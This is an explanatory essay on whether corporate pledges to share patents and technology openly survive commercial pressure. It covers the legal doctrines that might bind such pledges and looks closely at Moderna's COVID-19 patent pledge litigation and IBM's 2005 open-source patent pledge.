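# Do corporate pledges to share technology openly survive commercial pressure?

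## What an openness pledge is and what can make it binding

An openness pledge is a company's public promise, made without payment, to let others use its technology. The technology may be a patented invention, a computer program, data or a trained AI model. Patent and copyright law let owners stop others from using such things, or charge them for it. A company that makes a pledge gives up part of that power but usually keeps ownership. In 2005, IBM promised not to enforce 500 patents against open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and pass on. In 2014, the electric-car maker Tesla announced that it would not sue anyone who used its patents in good faith. Seed producers, vaccine makers and AI developers have made similar promises.

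Most of the scholarship concerns patents. The broadest survey is *Patent Pledges* (2015) by the law professor Jorge Contreras, who places pledges between full commercial use of a patent and abandonment of it to the public. Under this definition, the company receives nothing for the promise itself, though users of the patent may still have to pay. Companies that help write technical standards such as Wi-Fi often promise only to license their patents on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" (FRAND) terms, which allow them to charge a royalty.

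### Why a company gives rights away

The most common motive for a pledge, which Contreras calls inducement, is to get other firms to adopt a technology the company favours. The company expects to earn more from the technology's spread than from charging for it. In the 1980s Philips and Sony licensed the compact disc on attractive terms to anyone who wanted to make discs or players, and the format soon overtook cassettes and records. IBM's support for Linux, a free operating system, helped it sell servers and services. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler, whom Contreras cites, found that IBM's revenue from Linux-related services grew within four years from almost nothing to double its revenue from all patent-related sources. Barnett (2010), in *The Host's Dilemma*, describes the same behaviour in smartphones, where firms with proprietary products formed non-profit consortia and licensed openly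 to promote their operating systems.

A company that makes an openness pledge most needs to persuade outside developers, who hesitate to build on a platform if its owner could later block or charge them. The pledge removes some of that fear. Once developers have trained staff and designed products around the platform, leaving it becomes expensive, which economists call lock-in. The company would therefore profit most from breaking the pledge at about the time it no longer needs the pledge to win them over.

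Some companies make pledges to reduce lawsuits. Under the Defensive Patent License, a firm licenses its patents to every other firm that makes the same commitment, and can revoke the licence of a member that sues another member or sells a patent to an outsider. Many ordinary pledges include a milder clause, called defensive termination, which ends the permission for anyone who sues the pledging company. The company can still use its patents to countersue, so it gives up less than its announcement may suggest.

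A company can also make its pledge to a regulator. In 2012 Apple, Google and Microsoft each assured the US Department of Justice that they would not seek court orders blocking products that used certain wireless standards. The department was then reviewing several large patent deals, and it cited the assurances when it approved the deals.

The remaining motive is goodwill, which firms can earn while giving up little. In the Eco-Patent Commons, begun in 2008, thirteen large firms including IBM, Sony and DuPont promised not to enforce selected patents against environmentally useful products. One of IBM's patents covered a cardboard packaging insert. The economists Bronwyn Hall and Christian Helmers later found that the firms had pledged very small shares of their patent portfolios, and that the pledged patents tended to be narrower and more derivative than others in their class.

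Contreras inferred these motives mainly from documents. *Motives for Patent Pledges* (Ehrnsperger and Tietze, 2019) drew on 30 interviews as well as an analysis of 50 published pledges. Fifteen of the interviewees worked or had worked for an organisation that had made a pledge. The study found thirteen motives, and the main one was to spread a technology. Managers may well describe their employers' motives favourably, but wanting more people to use a product is not a very flattering motive, and it matches what the documents suggest. The study began with a pilot among eight heads of small firms around Cambridge, England, all of whom were hesitant about pledges.

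### Forms of pledge, from weakest to strongest

A statement of intent announces what a company plans to do but creates no duty. In 2011, 33 web businesses, including Airbnb and Dropbox, promised "no first use of software patents" against companies with fewer than 25 people. Maracke and Metzger (2016) note in *Playing Nice with Patents* that the promise is explicitly not legally binding.

A covenant not to sue is firmer. The rights holder promises not to bring infringement claims against users who meet stated conditions. Members of the Eco-Patent Commons gave such a covenant to users whose products saved resources, cut pollution or brought some other environmental benefit.

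A licence is permission, on stated terms, to do what a patent or copyright would otherwise forbid. In the United States, a patent licence differs little from a covenant not to sue. A US appeals court reasoned in 2009 that because a patent gives its owner only the right to exclude others, a patent licence is only freedom from suit. German courts may see a larger difference. In 2010 the district court in Mannheim read a covenant in a settlement as binding only the two parties to it, and a later owner of the patent successfully enforced the patent.

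The weaker kind of licence is revocable, meaning the owner can end it. Many pledges fall between revocable and irrevocable, because the company can end the permission only for a stated cause. Patent Commons' *About Commitments*, a guide to a library of patent promises, lists defensive termination as a usual part of these promises, along with a reserved right to end the commitment when a user breaks its terms. Google's 2013 pledge to open-source developers lets Google cut off anyone who sues it for patent infringement, and anyone with a direct financial interest in such a suit.

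The grantor of an irrevocable licence cannot withdraw it, while a perpetual licence has no end date. A company can offer one without the other. For example, the *Open COVID Pledge* that Unified Patents, a patent-defence company, issued during the pandemic "irrevocably" grants everyone a free worldwide licence, but only for a set period and only for the purpose of ending the pandemic and limiting its harm.

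Dedication to the public domain goes further than any licence, because the owner gives up the right itself and a later buyer has nothing to enforce. It covers only what exists on the day of the dedication. For anything created later, the strongest arrangement is to give an independent custodian legal rights it can use if the company stops sharing. The Open Invention Network is a partial example. It buys patents with money from a small group of funding members, which by late 2014 included IBM, Google and Red Hat, and licenses them free to more than a thousand firms. In return, those firms promise not to assert their own patents against Linux. No single member therefore controls the network's patents, but the network cannot make a member publish anything new.

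Contreras (2025), in *Patent pledges as portfolio management tools*, sorts patent pledges into three types by legal structure. Type A is a unilateral covenant, or one-sided promise. Type B is a bilateral commitment with an identifiable other party. Type C is a public licence, open to anyone who accepts its terms, and the Open COVID Pledge appears to be one. Each structure invites a different legal argument.

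### What can hold a company to its word

When Maracke and Metzger surveyed US and German law in 2016, no court had tested a voluntary patent pledge. The High Court in England has since ruled on Moderna's promise not to enforce its COVID-19 patents. *The nature, scope and validity of patent pledges* (2024) reports that the court examined the idea of consent in that decision. Much of the law on patent pledges still consists of arguments by analogy.

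In a hypothetical case, Halden, a maker of water pumps, writes on its website, "Anyone may build pumps with our patents, free of charge, forever." Ana Ruiz, who owns a workshop, reads this and spends $200,000 on a production line. Four years later, Halden takes the page down and sues her.

**Contract.** In common-law countries such as the United States, a contract needs an offer, an acceptance and consideration, meaning something that each side gives in exchange. Ruiz gave Halden nothing. In a 2013 interview on the site Patent Progress, *Jorge Contreras Patent Pledges Outside Standards Setting Organizations*, Contreras said that a one-sided statement on a website has none of the attributes the law requires of a contract. Maracke and Metzger see a possible exception when a pledge sets conditions, because a user who complies with them has arguably given something in return. Halden's unconditional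 pledge may therefore bind it less than a pledge with conditions would.

German law does not require consideration for a contract. If Halden's words showed an intention to be bound, Ruiz could accept the offer by building pumps, without telling Halden. She would then have a good case in Berlin, although the same case would be doubtful in Boston.

**Waiver and consent.** A waiver is the voluntary surrender of a known right. The US Supreme Court held in 1927 that any language from which a user may properly infer the patent owner's consent can amount to a licence. It described such a licence as a mere waiver of the right to sue. Halden's sentence fits that description well. If a court agreed, Ruiz would have a defence to the lawsuit. Ruiz would also have an argument against anyone who bought the patents from Halden, because a buyer takes a US patent subject to existing licences. One objection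 is that a licence normally has identifiable parties, while Halden addressed everyone and kept no record of who received the pledge. Open-source licences weaken this objection because they also address everyone.

In Germany, a full waiver of a patent requires a signed declaration to the patent office, so a pledge posted on a web page does not waive the patent. The pledge may still count as simple consent. The German Federal Court relied on such consent in 2010 to excuse Google's display of thumbnail images, and held that the owner can revoke it for the future but not for the past. On this reasoning, if Halden revoked its consent, it could collect nothing for the pumps Ruiz has already built, but she would have to stop making new ones. The value of her production line would then depend on what Halden allowed her to do with it.

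**Estoppel** is a rule that can stop someone from contradicting a promise or earlier conduct that another party reasonably relied on. Under the US version for promises, promissory estoppel, a court can enforce a promise without a contract if the company should reasonably have expected it to lead someone to act, it did so, and only enforcement can avoid injustice. Ruiz's claim looks strong if she can prove that she read the page and bought the machinery because of it. A dated email to her bank would help prove this.

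If a second workshop built the same pump without ever seeing the page, its defence would fail because it had not relied on the promise. Such users are common. Some do not know that a patent covers their product, and others buy a component without knowing what is inside it. One study that Contreras cites found 251 technical standards in a single laptop, far more than most manufacturers could check for promises.

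Even Ruiz has reason to worry. Maracke and Metzger stress that a company can revoke the promise behind a promissory estoppel claim at any time, and a court may limit the remedy to what justice requires. She might win protection for what she has already built but no right to expand.

A related rule, equitable estoppel, covers misleading conduct, including silence. End Software Patents' *The value of promises and estoppel defences* describes a 2013 appeal ruling in which a patent owner lost the right to sue a developer after waiting four and a half years. If Halden had known about Ruiz's pumps and its silence had led her to think it would not object, she would have a second argument, but she would again have to show reliance.

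Contreras (2015), in *A Market Reliance Theory for FRAND Commitments and Other Patent Pledges*, proposes to shift this burden of proof. The proposal is modeled on the "fraud-on-the-market" theory in US securities law, under which investors need not prove they read a false statement, because courts presume they relied on a market price that reflected it. Contreras would likewise have courts presume that everyone in a market relied on a public pledge, unless the patent owner showed that a user had knowingly rejected it. The second workshop would then win, and the pledge would also bind a company that bought Halden's patents.

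Contreras concedes that presuming reliance makes sense only where pledges are fairly common and well understood, as they are in telecommunications standards. Courts had not tested the theory when Maracke and Metzger wrote. *An Estoppel Doctrine for Patented Standards* argues that the existing rules on waiver, estoppel, implied licences and competition leave gaps, and proposes a narrower doctrine, limited to technologies that lock in their users.

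Contreras would make enforcement depend on a pledge's purpose. He would enforce pledges meant to induce investment, usually enforce those that seek matching promises from other firms, sometimes enforce promises of self-restraint, and seldom enforce philanthropic pledges, because few people spend money relying on them. But companies mix their motives, and Contreras notes that Tesla's pledge served a market and an environmental cause at once. His rule would therefore give a company that wants to avoid being bound a reason to describe its pledge as philanthropic.

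**Charitable trust.** The people who control property in a charitable trust have a legal duty to use it for a stated charitable purpose, and in the United States a state attorney general can sue to enforce that duty. Halden's pledge does not create such a trust, because Halden is an ordinary company and never set the patents aside for a charity. The answer could be different if it had transferred them to a non-profit whose founding documents required free access. Even then, Ruiz would depend largely on the attorney general, since members of the public seldom have standing, the right to bring such a case themselves.

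**Consumer and competition law.** The US Federal Trade Commission treats a company's statements about how it handles personal data as enforceable promises and brings cases against companies that break them. It can also act against unfair methods of competition. Halden's sentence might interest such an agency if many buyers or rivals had lost money by believing it, but the agency decides which cases to bring.

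Ruiz could bring a competition claim herself. In a dispute between the chipmakers Broadcom and Qualcomm, a US appeals court accepted in 2007 that an intentionally false promise to license patents essential to a standard can harm competition. But Ruiz would have to show similar harm to a market, and a broken promise to one workshop is far from enough. She also could not show deception if Halden meant its promise when it made it.

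### The version already released and the next one

A company can go back on openness by trying to take back what it has already released or by declining to release the next version. Most open licences prevent only the first.

An open-source licence attaches to particular code. Contreras quotes the programmer Richard Stallman's remark that a licence from Sun Microsystems "applies to specific code and nothing else." A company that owns all the rights in a program can therefore publish version 4 under a perpetual and irrevocable licence, then sell version 5 on restrictive terms, without breaking the licence. Issuing future versions of a work under different terms is called relicensing. Users may keep version 4 and may start a fork, a separate project that continues from the last openly licensed version, but they must then find their own engineers.

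Copyleft is an open-source licence term that requires anyone who passes on modified code to share it under the same licence. It binds the people who receive the code but not the copyright owner, who needs no licence to use its own work. If outside contributors keep the copyright in the parts they wrote, the company needs their permission to depart from the old terms, but many companies ask contributors to grant broad permissions in advance.

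With both patents and AI models, sharing existing technology does not by itself commit a company to sharing what it develops next. Google's pledge listed specific patents, 241 of them when Contreras wrote, and such a list does not cover inventions the company patents later. An AI developer that publishes open weights, the parameters of a trained model, cannot recall the copies on other people's computers, but releasing the weights does not oblige it to publish its next model.

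A company can promise to keep releasing its technology openly. Such promises tend to appear in blog posts and interviews, the weakest of the forms above, while the well-drafted licences cover work that is already released.

### Four outcomes, and a count that nobody has made

A pledge can have four outcomes. It is *kept* if the company honours it as stated, *narrowed* if the company honours it for fewer users, uses or versions, *withdrawn* if the company ends it, and *unfulfilled* if the company promised something by a certain date or event and did not deliver it by then. Halden withdrew its pledge when it took the page down and sued. If it had instead limited the pledge to small workshops, it would have narrowed it. If it had promised to publish its drawings by June and had not done so, the pledge would be unfulfilled. These labels describe what the company did, whether or not the pledge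 was legally binding.

The largest record of such promises is the Patent Pledge Database, which Contreras began at American University in Washington in 2013. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *University of Copenhagen Assumes Stewardship of the Patent Pledge Database*, it held more than 300 pledges by 2020, and a research centre at Copenhagen took it over in 2025. Each entry gives the company, the date, the full text, the patents and a link to the original page, with a stored image in case that page moves or disappears.

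In 2011 the Eco-Patent Commons announced that Hitachi had pledged a patent on the recycling of parts. By mid-2012 the group no longer listed Hitachi as a member or included the patent in its catalogue, although its rules made every pledge irrevocable. The promise may still stand, but no one can now tell which patent it covers. Such losses are part of the case for the public registry of pledges that Contreras has proposed.

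The database also shows that companies rarely plan for the sale of their patents. At the start of 2015, Contreras counted 128 promises to license patents for free or not to assert them, but only three commitments that expressly bound later owners.

The project's table of pledges does not show what happened after they were made. An early version on infojustice, a site connected with the project, has columns for the terms and type of each commitment but none for the result. Two entries on promises IBM made in 2006 carry a note that there is no indication whether the company followed through. Researchers have studied why firms pledge, and Contreras, Hall and Helmers found that the Eco-Patent Commons did not spread its technologies. No study appears to have followed a set of pledges over time and counted how many were kept. The evidence therefore has to come from individual cases, where broken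 or disputed pledges are overrepresented because a company that keeps its pledge gives people little reason to sue it or write about it.

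## Moderna's promise not to enforce its COVID-19 patents

Moderna is a US biotechnology company that makes vaccines from messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. In October 2020 it had a COVID-19 vaccine in development, no products on the market, and patents that might cover its competitors' vaccines. It promised not to enforce those patents while the pandemic lasted. In August 2022 it began suing Pfizer and BioNTech, the makers of the rival vaccine Comirnaty. In July 2024 the High Court in London became the first court anywhere to rule on the promise, according to Wolters Kluwer's *This may hurt a bit…* (2024).

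### The promise and its small print

In a press release of 8 October 2020, Moderna (2020) wrote that "while the pandemic continues" it would not enforce its COVID-19 patents against anyone "making vaccines intended to combat the pandemic". It also offered to license its intellectual property, on request, for the period after the pandemic. It did not name a price for those licences or explain how a manufacturer would know that the pandemic had ended.

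The release ended with a standard legal paragraph about "forward-looking statements". US listed companies include such paragraphs to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits if their plans or forecasts turn out wrong. Moderna listed its stance on enforcing and licensing its patents among these statements. It said these statements were "neither promises nor guarantees" and warned readers against "undue reliance" on them.

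Contreras (2020), in *Deconstructing Moderna's COVID-19 Patent Pledge*, asked what would lead a private firm to give up valuable rights in a high-stakes market. Moderna's president, Stephen Hoge, gave one reason in an interview for Bloomberg Law's *Moderna Won't Enforce Covid Vaccine Patents During Pandemic* (2020), saying that investors had started to notice that the company's patents might apply to other coronavirus vaccines. The promise brought some goodwill and cost Moderna no immediate income, because no mRNA vaccine was yet on sale. Moderna later described itself in *Global Access to COVID-19 Vaccines* as the "first and only company" to make such a pledge.

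### The 2022 update and the lawsuits

On 7 March 2022, Moderna (2022) updated its pledge, promising to "never enforce" its COVID-19 patents against companies making vaccines in or for 92 low- and middle-income countries, as long as the vaccines were solely for use there. These countries belonged to the Gavi COVAX Advance Market Commitment, an international programme to supply vaccines to poorer countries. Moderna's earlier promise had been limited to the pandemic, and the update made it permanent for companies supplying these countries. The pledge did not cover vaccines made in one of the 92 countries and exported to a richer one.

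Everywhere else, Moderna expected users of its technology to respect its intellectual property and offered them licences on commercially reasonable terms. It justified this by saying that in these countries "vaccine supply is no longer a barrier to access", and added that the licences would help it invest in new vaccines. The chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, was blunter in the *Wall Street Journal*, where he asked why, with plenty of vaccine available, Moderna should not "get rewarded for the things we invented".

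Moderna was right about supply, at least in Britain, where clinics were throwing away surplus doses in July 2021. But it had promised not to enforce its patents during the pandemic, and the World Health Organization (WHO) kept its declaration of a global emergency in place until 5 May 2023.

Moderna presented the update mainly as good news for poorer countries. Meyer (2022), in *If Moderna thought its COVID patent pledge would fend off critics*, described it as a response to criticism over vaccine inequality. Moderna did not explicitly write that it was ending the promise for richer countries, and Pfizer and BioNTech later argued that a reader could not have understood the update that way.

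Starting in August 2022, Moderna sued the two companies in the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Ireland and Belgium. It sought money for sales from 8 March 2022, the day after the update, but did not try to take Comirnaty off the market. The sums could be large. Wolters Kluwer put Comirnaty's worldwide sales since the start of 2021 at more than $75 billion.

The High Court of England and Wales held two trials and gave both judgments on 2 July 2024. In the first, Mr Justice Meade found one Moderna patent invalid and another, EP 949, valid. EP 949 covers a chemically modified form of mRNA. Pfizer and BioNTech had admitted infringing both patents if the patents were valid, according to the court's *Judgment Summary Mr Justice Meade Moderna v Pfizer* (2024). They therefore needed to rely on Moderna's promise as a defence, and Mr Justice Richards considered that defence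 in the second trial.

### Whom the promise covered, and until when

In the High Court of England and Wales judgment *Pfizer Inc & Anor v Modernatx Inc* (2024), Richards first considered whether the promise covered Pfizer and BioNTech. Moderna argued that it did not, because its patents had never been a barrier to them. The two companies had begun work on their vaccine in January 2020, had agreed in July to supply Britain with 30 million doses, and insisted that they were using their own technology.

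Richards disagreed, because Moderna had addressed its promise to everyone making vaccines to combat the pandemic. It had mentioned that other vaccines in development might use its technology and had not excluded their makers. He added that a manufacturer can sincerely but mistakenly believe it infringes no patent, so the companies' confidence in their own technology did not exclude them from the promise.

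It was harder to decide when the promise ended. Moderna argued that the pandemic ended in each country once a shortage of vaccine no longer limited access there, which meant it was over in Britain by July 2021. Richards thought a reasonable reader would find a country-by-country pandemic a contradiction in terms. When Moderna made the promise, regulators in Europe and the United States had not yet authorised any vaccine, and nobody could be sure that an ample supply would end the pandemic.

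Pfizer and BioNTech proposed that the promise ended on the date the WHO ended the emergency, but Moderna had not mentioned the WHO's declaration in its promise. Richards concluded that the promise had no clear end date, although he preferred the WHO's date if he had to choose. He considered this a serious gap, because a company making and selling vaccine every day would need to know exactly when it began to infringe.

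### Why the boilerplate let Moderna change its mind

Richards accepted that the paragraph on forward-looking statements came from securities law and was largely boilerplate. Congress had passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act in 1995 because shareholders were routinely suing companies after their share prices moved sharply. The act protects a company if it identifies a statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings.

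He nevertheless held that a reasonable reader would check which statements the warnings applied to, and would find that they covered Moderna's statement about its patents. It followed that Moderna had reserved the right to change its mind and enforce its patents during the pandemic, and that even before it did, the statement was not a promise or a guarantee.

Pfizer and BioNTech objected that this reading defeated the purpose of the announcement, because a manufacturer would hardly spend large sums on a vaccine if Moderna could change its mind the following month. Richards replied that the announcement was still useful because manufacturers could infer from it that Moderna would probably agree to a binding contract if asked. Such a contract could also have fixed the end date. This answer is reasonable for a company with Pfizer's lawyers, but it treats a public promise as only an invitation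 to negotiate, and a smaller manufacturer might not have realised that it needed to negotiate.

In Richards's view, the 2022 update was clear enough to end the permission for richer countries. Moderna had not declared the pandemic over, but it did not have to, because it had kept the right to change its mind.

### No contract and no claim of reliance

Pfizer and BioNTech argued that Moderna could not withdraw its promise because the promise had become a contract. Under the law of Massachusetts, where Moderna has its headquarters, people can accept some offers by doing what was requested, such as finding a lost watch for a reward. The companies argued that Moderna had asked for vaccines and that they had accepted by making them.

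The High Court found that Moderna's statement was not an offer. Moderna had described the statement as "neither promises nor guarantees", which does not show an intention to be bound, and the vague end date also suggested that it had no such intention.

Richards also found, for reasons that did not depend on the boilerplate, that Pfizer and BioNTech had not accepted an offer. A court has to look at the circumstances to decide whether conduct amounts to acceptance, because someone who returns a lost watch may want the reward or may simply be honest. Pfizer and BioNTech were already making their vaccine and had signed contracts to deliver it before Moderna made its promise, and they would have carried on without it. For the same reasons, they had given Moderna nothing in exchange.

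Estoppel, the most obvious way to enforce a one-sided promise, would have required the companies to show that they had relied on it, but not that they had a contract. They had argued estoppel and implied licence under US law, but abandoned both before the trial. They also conceded that they were not claiming to have relied on the promise when they made their vaccine. Richards therefore did not have to rule on estoppel or weigh evidence of reliance.

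The companies turned instead to waiver, which does not require reliance under US federal law. They argued that by promising not to sue for a certain period, Moderna had permanently given up the right to sue over anything they did in that period. No US court had decided whether such a temporary promise could waive patent rights. Of the two expert witnesses, Kathleen O'Malley, a retired federal appeals judge, thought it could, while Donald Chisum, who wrote a leading treatise on patents, thought it could not. He worried that if it could, users would avoid the reliance requirement by calling an estoppel claim a waiver.

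Richards preferred Chisum's view. He added that Moderna could in any case retract a waiver until the companies had materially changed their position because of it, and that a US waiver would not decide a claim about UK patents.

### Consent until 7 March 2022

The defence that Moderna had consented to the use of its patents partly succeeded. Under the UK Patents Act, a company infringes a patent only if it acts without the owner's consent. Moderna argued that a promise not to sue is different from consent. Richards agreed that the two can differ for other kinds of property. For example, a car's owner might promise not to sue a neighbour who borrows it, but still not consent to the loan. But a patent is only a right to stop others, so an owner who promises not to enforce it has in effect consented to its use.

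The High Court held that Pfizer and BioNTech had Moderna's consent from 8 October 2020 to 7 March 2022. They did not need a contract to use that consent as a defence, but without one, Moderna could withdraw its consent at any time without notice.

Even this limited protection may be open to challenge. In an earlier case, an English appeal judge wrote that consent to infringement "must mean contractual consent". Neither side cited the remark, and Richards decided that it was not binding and concerned a different question. If a higher court took it literally, a pledge without a contract would give users no defence, even for what they did before it was withdrawn.

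### Three end dates and the money

The parties' dates and the court's lie 22 months apart from first to last.

| End of the permission | Who proposed it | Consequence for damages in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Moderna, because Britain had surplus vaccine | Still no direct claim for sales before 8 March 2022, but Moderna could argue that earlier infringement had given its rivals a head start and should increase the damages for later sales |
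| 7 March 2022 | The High Court, because Moderna's update withdrew consent | Damages for sales from 8 March 2022 |
| 5 May 2023 | Pfizer and BioNTech, because the WHO ended the emergency | No damages for the 14 months after the update, only for later sales |

Moderna's July 2021 date would have helped the company less than it seems, because it had chosen not to claim for sales made before the update. It had reserved only the head-start argument. The ruling appears to defeat that argument too, since sales made with Moderna's consent were not infringements.

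The 14 months between the second and third dates mattered more. Comirnaty once brought in nearly $38 billion a year, according to The Global Legal Post's *Covid-19 vaccine battle between Moderna, Pfizer and BioNTech heats up*, but only $3.38 billion in the last quarter of 2024. These figures are worldwide, and Britain accounts for only part of them, but they suggest that a month of sales in 2022 was worth far more to Moderna than a later month.

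### Was the boilerplate decisive?

In *Moderna's U.K. Vaccine Patent Pledge Cut Short by Boilerplate*, Contreras (2024) welcomed the court's finding that the promise had legal force but thought that Richards gave the boilerplate "inordinate" weight. Companies use this wording to protect themselves from disappointed shareholders, and Contreras thought it almost certainly played no part in Moderna's thinking about the pledge. He would have held Moderna to its promise until May 2023. More broadly, he worried that industries from telecommunications to agriculture depend on patent pledges, many of which would be worth little if companies could retract them at will.

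The judgment's best reply is that Moderna's paragraph was not purely generic, because it specifically listed the company's stance on enforcing its patents among the statements that were not promises. If Hoge's account of the motive is right, investors were also part of the intended audience. But Moderna wrote in 2022 that it had "voluntarily committed" not to enforce its patents, and it called the update a pledge. Having taken credit for the commitment, it is in a weak position to argue that it never made one.

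The boilerplate probably affected the result less than Contreras suggests. Without it, Pfizer and BioNTech would still have failed to show that they accepted an offer, their waiver argument would still have failed because the promise was temporary, and Moderna could still have withdrawn simple consent. The boilerplate would do more harm to someone like Ana Ruiz, who spent money because of a pledge and could prove it. Her estoppel claim would depend on whether her reliance was reasonable, and the company would point to its warning against "undue reliance".

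Contreras also believes that Pfizer could have proved without much difficulty that it relied on the promise. He argues that even if Pfizer would have made the vaccine anyway, "it certainly would have priced it differently" had it expected to pay Moderna a royalty. The timing makes this possible, because Pfizer signed supply agreements with the British government on 12 October 2020, four days after the promise.

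But the companies offered the court no such evidence, and they had always maintained that they were using their own technology. A company that believes it owes no royalty has little reason to include one in its price. Mayer Brown's *Moderna COVID patent case to set tone for future litigation* (2024) reported in February 2024 that the companies said they had reasonably relied on Moderna's promises, but by the London trial in May they had dropped that argument.

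### Appeals and other courts

The Court of Appeal ruled for Moderna in August 2025, but on the validity of a patent rather than on the pledge. In *ModernaTX -v- Pfizer and others* (2025), an appeal from Meade's judgment on the patents, three judges unanimously upheld EP 949 against the argument that its invention was not new. The appeal did not cover the second patent, which had been decided in Pfizer and BioNTech's favour. The UK Supreme Court refused BioNTech permission to appeal on 8 December 2025. *BioNTech Manufacturing GmbH and another v ModernaTX Inc and others* (2025) again lists only the patent's validity as the issue. Klos (2025), writing for the legal news site JUVE Patent, reported that the separate pledge case had concluded. Richards's reasoning on the pledge therefore stands, but as the view of a single trial judge.

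On 5 March 2025, Germany's Düsseldorf Regional Court also held that Moderna had revoked its permission with the press release of 7 March 2022 (Klos, 2025, *Moderna and Freshfields triumph in Düsseldorf against BioNTech and Pfizer*). It ordered Pfizer and BioNTech to pay damages and to disclose their prices and profits. The ruling fits the German rule that an owner can withdraw simple consent for the future but not for the past. BioNTech and Pfizer appealed.

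A court in The Hague cancelled the Dutch part of EP 949 in December 2023, so unless Moderna won on appeal, there was no infringement of it for the pledge to excuse. The Irish case had started but was paused by the time of the London judgments, according to Pinsent Masons' *Patent judgments highlight ramifications of Covid vaccine pledges*.

The American case would be the best test of the arguments that the companies dropped in London, but it has produced no ruling on the pledge. BioSpace's *Moderna Gets Win in COVID-19 Patent Dispute with Pfizer, BioNTech* reported that Judge Richard Stearns had put the case on hold in 2024 while the US patent office reviewed Moderna's patents. On the day of the Düsseldorf ruling, the office's appeal board found two of them invalid. *A return to normalcy*, a 2026 overview of the vaccine disputes, describes further rulings by the board and the federal appeals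 court that invalidated or narrowed important patents in the field. If Moderna has no valid US patent to enforce against Comirnaty, an American court will not need to interpret its promise. Moderna's *Commitments and Contingencies* still listed the suit as outstanding at the end of 2025.

The European Patent Office could also make the pledge irrelevant. In January 2026 its appeal board dismissed Moderna's appeal over EP 565, the patent Meade had found invalid, and scheduled the challenge to EP 949 for September 2026. Klos expected the German appeal court to wait for the EP 949 decision, because revoking that patent would undermine Moderna's claims for damages across Europe.

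In February 2026, BioNTech sued Moderna in the United States over a newer vaccine, mNEXSPIKE. BioNTech's subsidiary CureVac has also sued Moderna in Delaware, and Moderna has countersued, according to Law360's *Moderna Hits CureVac With Countersuit In COVID Vax Fight*. Economía Digital's *BioNTech denuncia en Barcelona a Rovi y Moderna por la patente* (2026) reported that BioNTech also sued Moderna and two manufacturing companies, Rovi and Recipharm Monts, in Barcelona in November 2026. Separately, Moderna has agreed to pay up to $2.25 billion to settle claims by Arbutus and Genevant over the fatty particles that carry mRNA into cells.

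Moderna narrowed its pledge. It extended the promise for manufacturers supplying the 92 poorer countries, and has sued Pfizer and BioNTech only in countries outside that group. But it ended the protection for manufacturers supplying the rest of the world 14 months before the WHO declared the emergency over.

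## IBM and Tesla: patents opened on conditions

Moderna did not make clear when its promise would end. IBM was more specific in its pledge of January 2005, which listed 500 patents by number, defined the software that qualified and named the one act that would end a user's protection. The companies in the Eco-Patent Commons set similar conditions in 2008. In 2014 Tesla asked only that people use its technology "in good faith", and its announcement did not define that phrase.

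### The 500 patents

IBM made its pledge during a legal fight over Linux. In March 2003 the SCO Group, a software company, sued IBM for $1 billion, alleging that IBM had wrongly copied SCO's Unix code into Linux. IBM countersued and helped set up a legal defence fund for customers SCO might target. In August 2004 Nick Donofrio, a senior vice president, said IBM had no intention of asserting its patents against the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, "unless of course we are forced to defend ourselves".

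The 2005 pledge applied to open-source software in general. According to Cover Pages' *IBM Proposes a Patent Commons for Royalty-Free Open Source Software Development* (2005), it covered the 500 listed US patents and their foreign counterparts. A program qualified if, on 11 January 2005, its licence was on the list kept by the Open Source Initiative, which certifies such licences. IBM could end the permission only for a party that filed a lawsuit asserting patents or other intellectual property against open-source software.

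IBM's clause protected open-source developers, whereas ordinary defensive termination protects the company that made the pledge. A firm could have lost its permission to use the patents by suing a volunteer programmer over open-source code, but not by suing IBM over a disk drive. The lawyer Larry Rosen compared the clause to the American nuclear shield over Europe. Open-source developers had few patents to retaliate with, and IBM was offering to retaliate for them.

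The offer was small compared with what IBM kept. The company held more than 40,000 patents worldwide, and at the rate it was receiving US patents in 2004, it could replace the 500 it offered in under two months. ADTmag's *IBM seen challenging software industry with release of patents* (2005) put the worth of those 500 to IBM at about $10 million, while analysts estimated that the company was collecting $1 billion or more a year from licensing its inventions.

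Developers welcomed the pledge but noticed that IBM could still use all its other patents against open-source programs. An analysis in Linux Today's *OSRM* raised the question of why IBM had stopped at 500. Florian Mueller, who campaigned against software patents, accused IBM of hypocrisy because it was lobbying for a European directive that he and others expected to allow such patents.

### The letter to TurboHercules

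Hercules is an open-source program that imitates an IBM mainframe, the kind of large computer that banks and governments use for their central systems. It lets mainframe software run on an ordinary server. The French company TurboHercules sold systems and support based on Hercules. It asked IBM to let customers license IBM's mainframe operating system for use on Hercules, and IBM refused in November 2009.

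IBM also suggested that the product might infringe its intellectual property. TurboHercules replied that developers, including some at IBM, had used Hercules for ten years without any such claim, and asked IBM which rights it meant. On 11 March 2010 Mark Anzani, chief technology officer of IBM's mainframe business, sent a list of patents that IBM "believes will be infringed by an emulator covering those elements". In *IBM Breaks Open Source Patent Pledge*, Maynard, the manager of the Hercules project, counted 106 patents and 67 applications on the list. Two of the patents were among the 500 that IBM had pledged.

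On 23 March TurboHercules announced that it had complained to the European Commission, the European Union's competition authority. It also said publicly that IBM had refused to identify its rights, although IBM had sent the list 12 days earlier. In April Mueller publicised the letter and called it a betrayal.

IBM's answers were not fully consistent. In a statement carried by eWeek, it denied having explicitly claimed that TurboHercules had violated the patents, and said it was only responding to the company's surprise that IBM had rights in the field. A spokesperson also said that the pledge was for "qualified" open-source individuals or companies. *Another IBM statement* (corbet, 2010) reports that IBM doubted that TurboHercules qualified, because it belonged to organisations that Microsoft and other IBM competitors had founded and funded. Then Daniel Frye, an IBM vice president, wrote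 in a note published by the Linux Foundation that IBM stood by the pledge and would not sue over infringement of any of the 500 patents by any open-source software. CCIA, a computer-industry trade group, complained that the statements conflicted.

The pledge does not support the argument about "qualified" companies, because it defines the software it covers and does not mention users' motives or allies. The licence for Hercules was on the approved list. Jones (2010), in *Why I Believe IBM is Free to Sue The Pants Off TurboHercules*, defended IBM by arguing instead that TurboHercules had given up its protection when it complained to the Commission. But a competition complaint is not a lawsuit asserting intellectual property against open-source software, and IBM had sent its list of patents before the complaint. Jones relied on Donofrio's exception for self-defence, which was part of the 2004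 promise about Linux.

Jones made a stronger point in noting that TurboHercules had itself asked for the list. Its full system also included a Hewlett-Packard server and ran on Windows, so the pledge did not cover everything the company sold.

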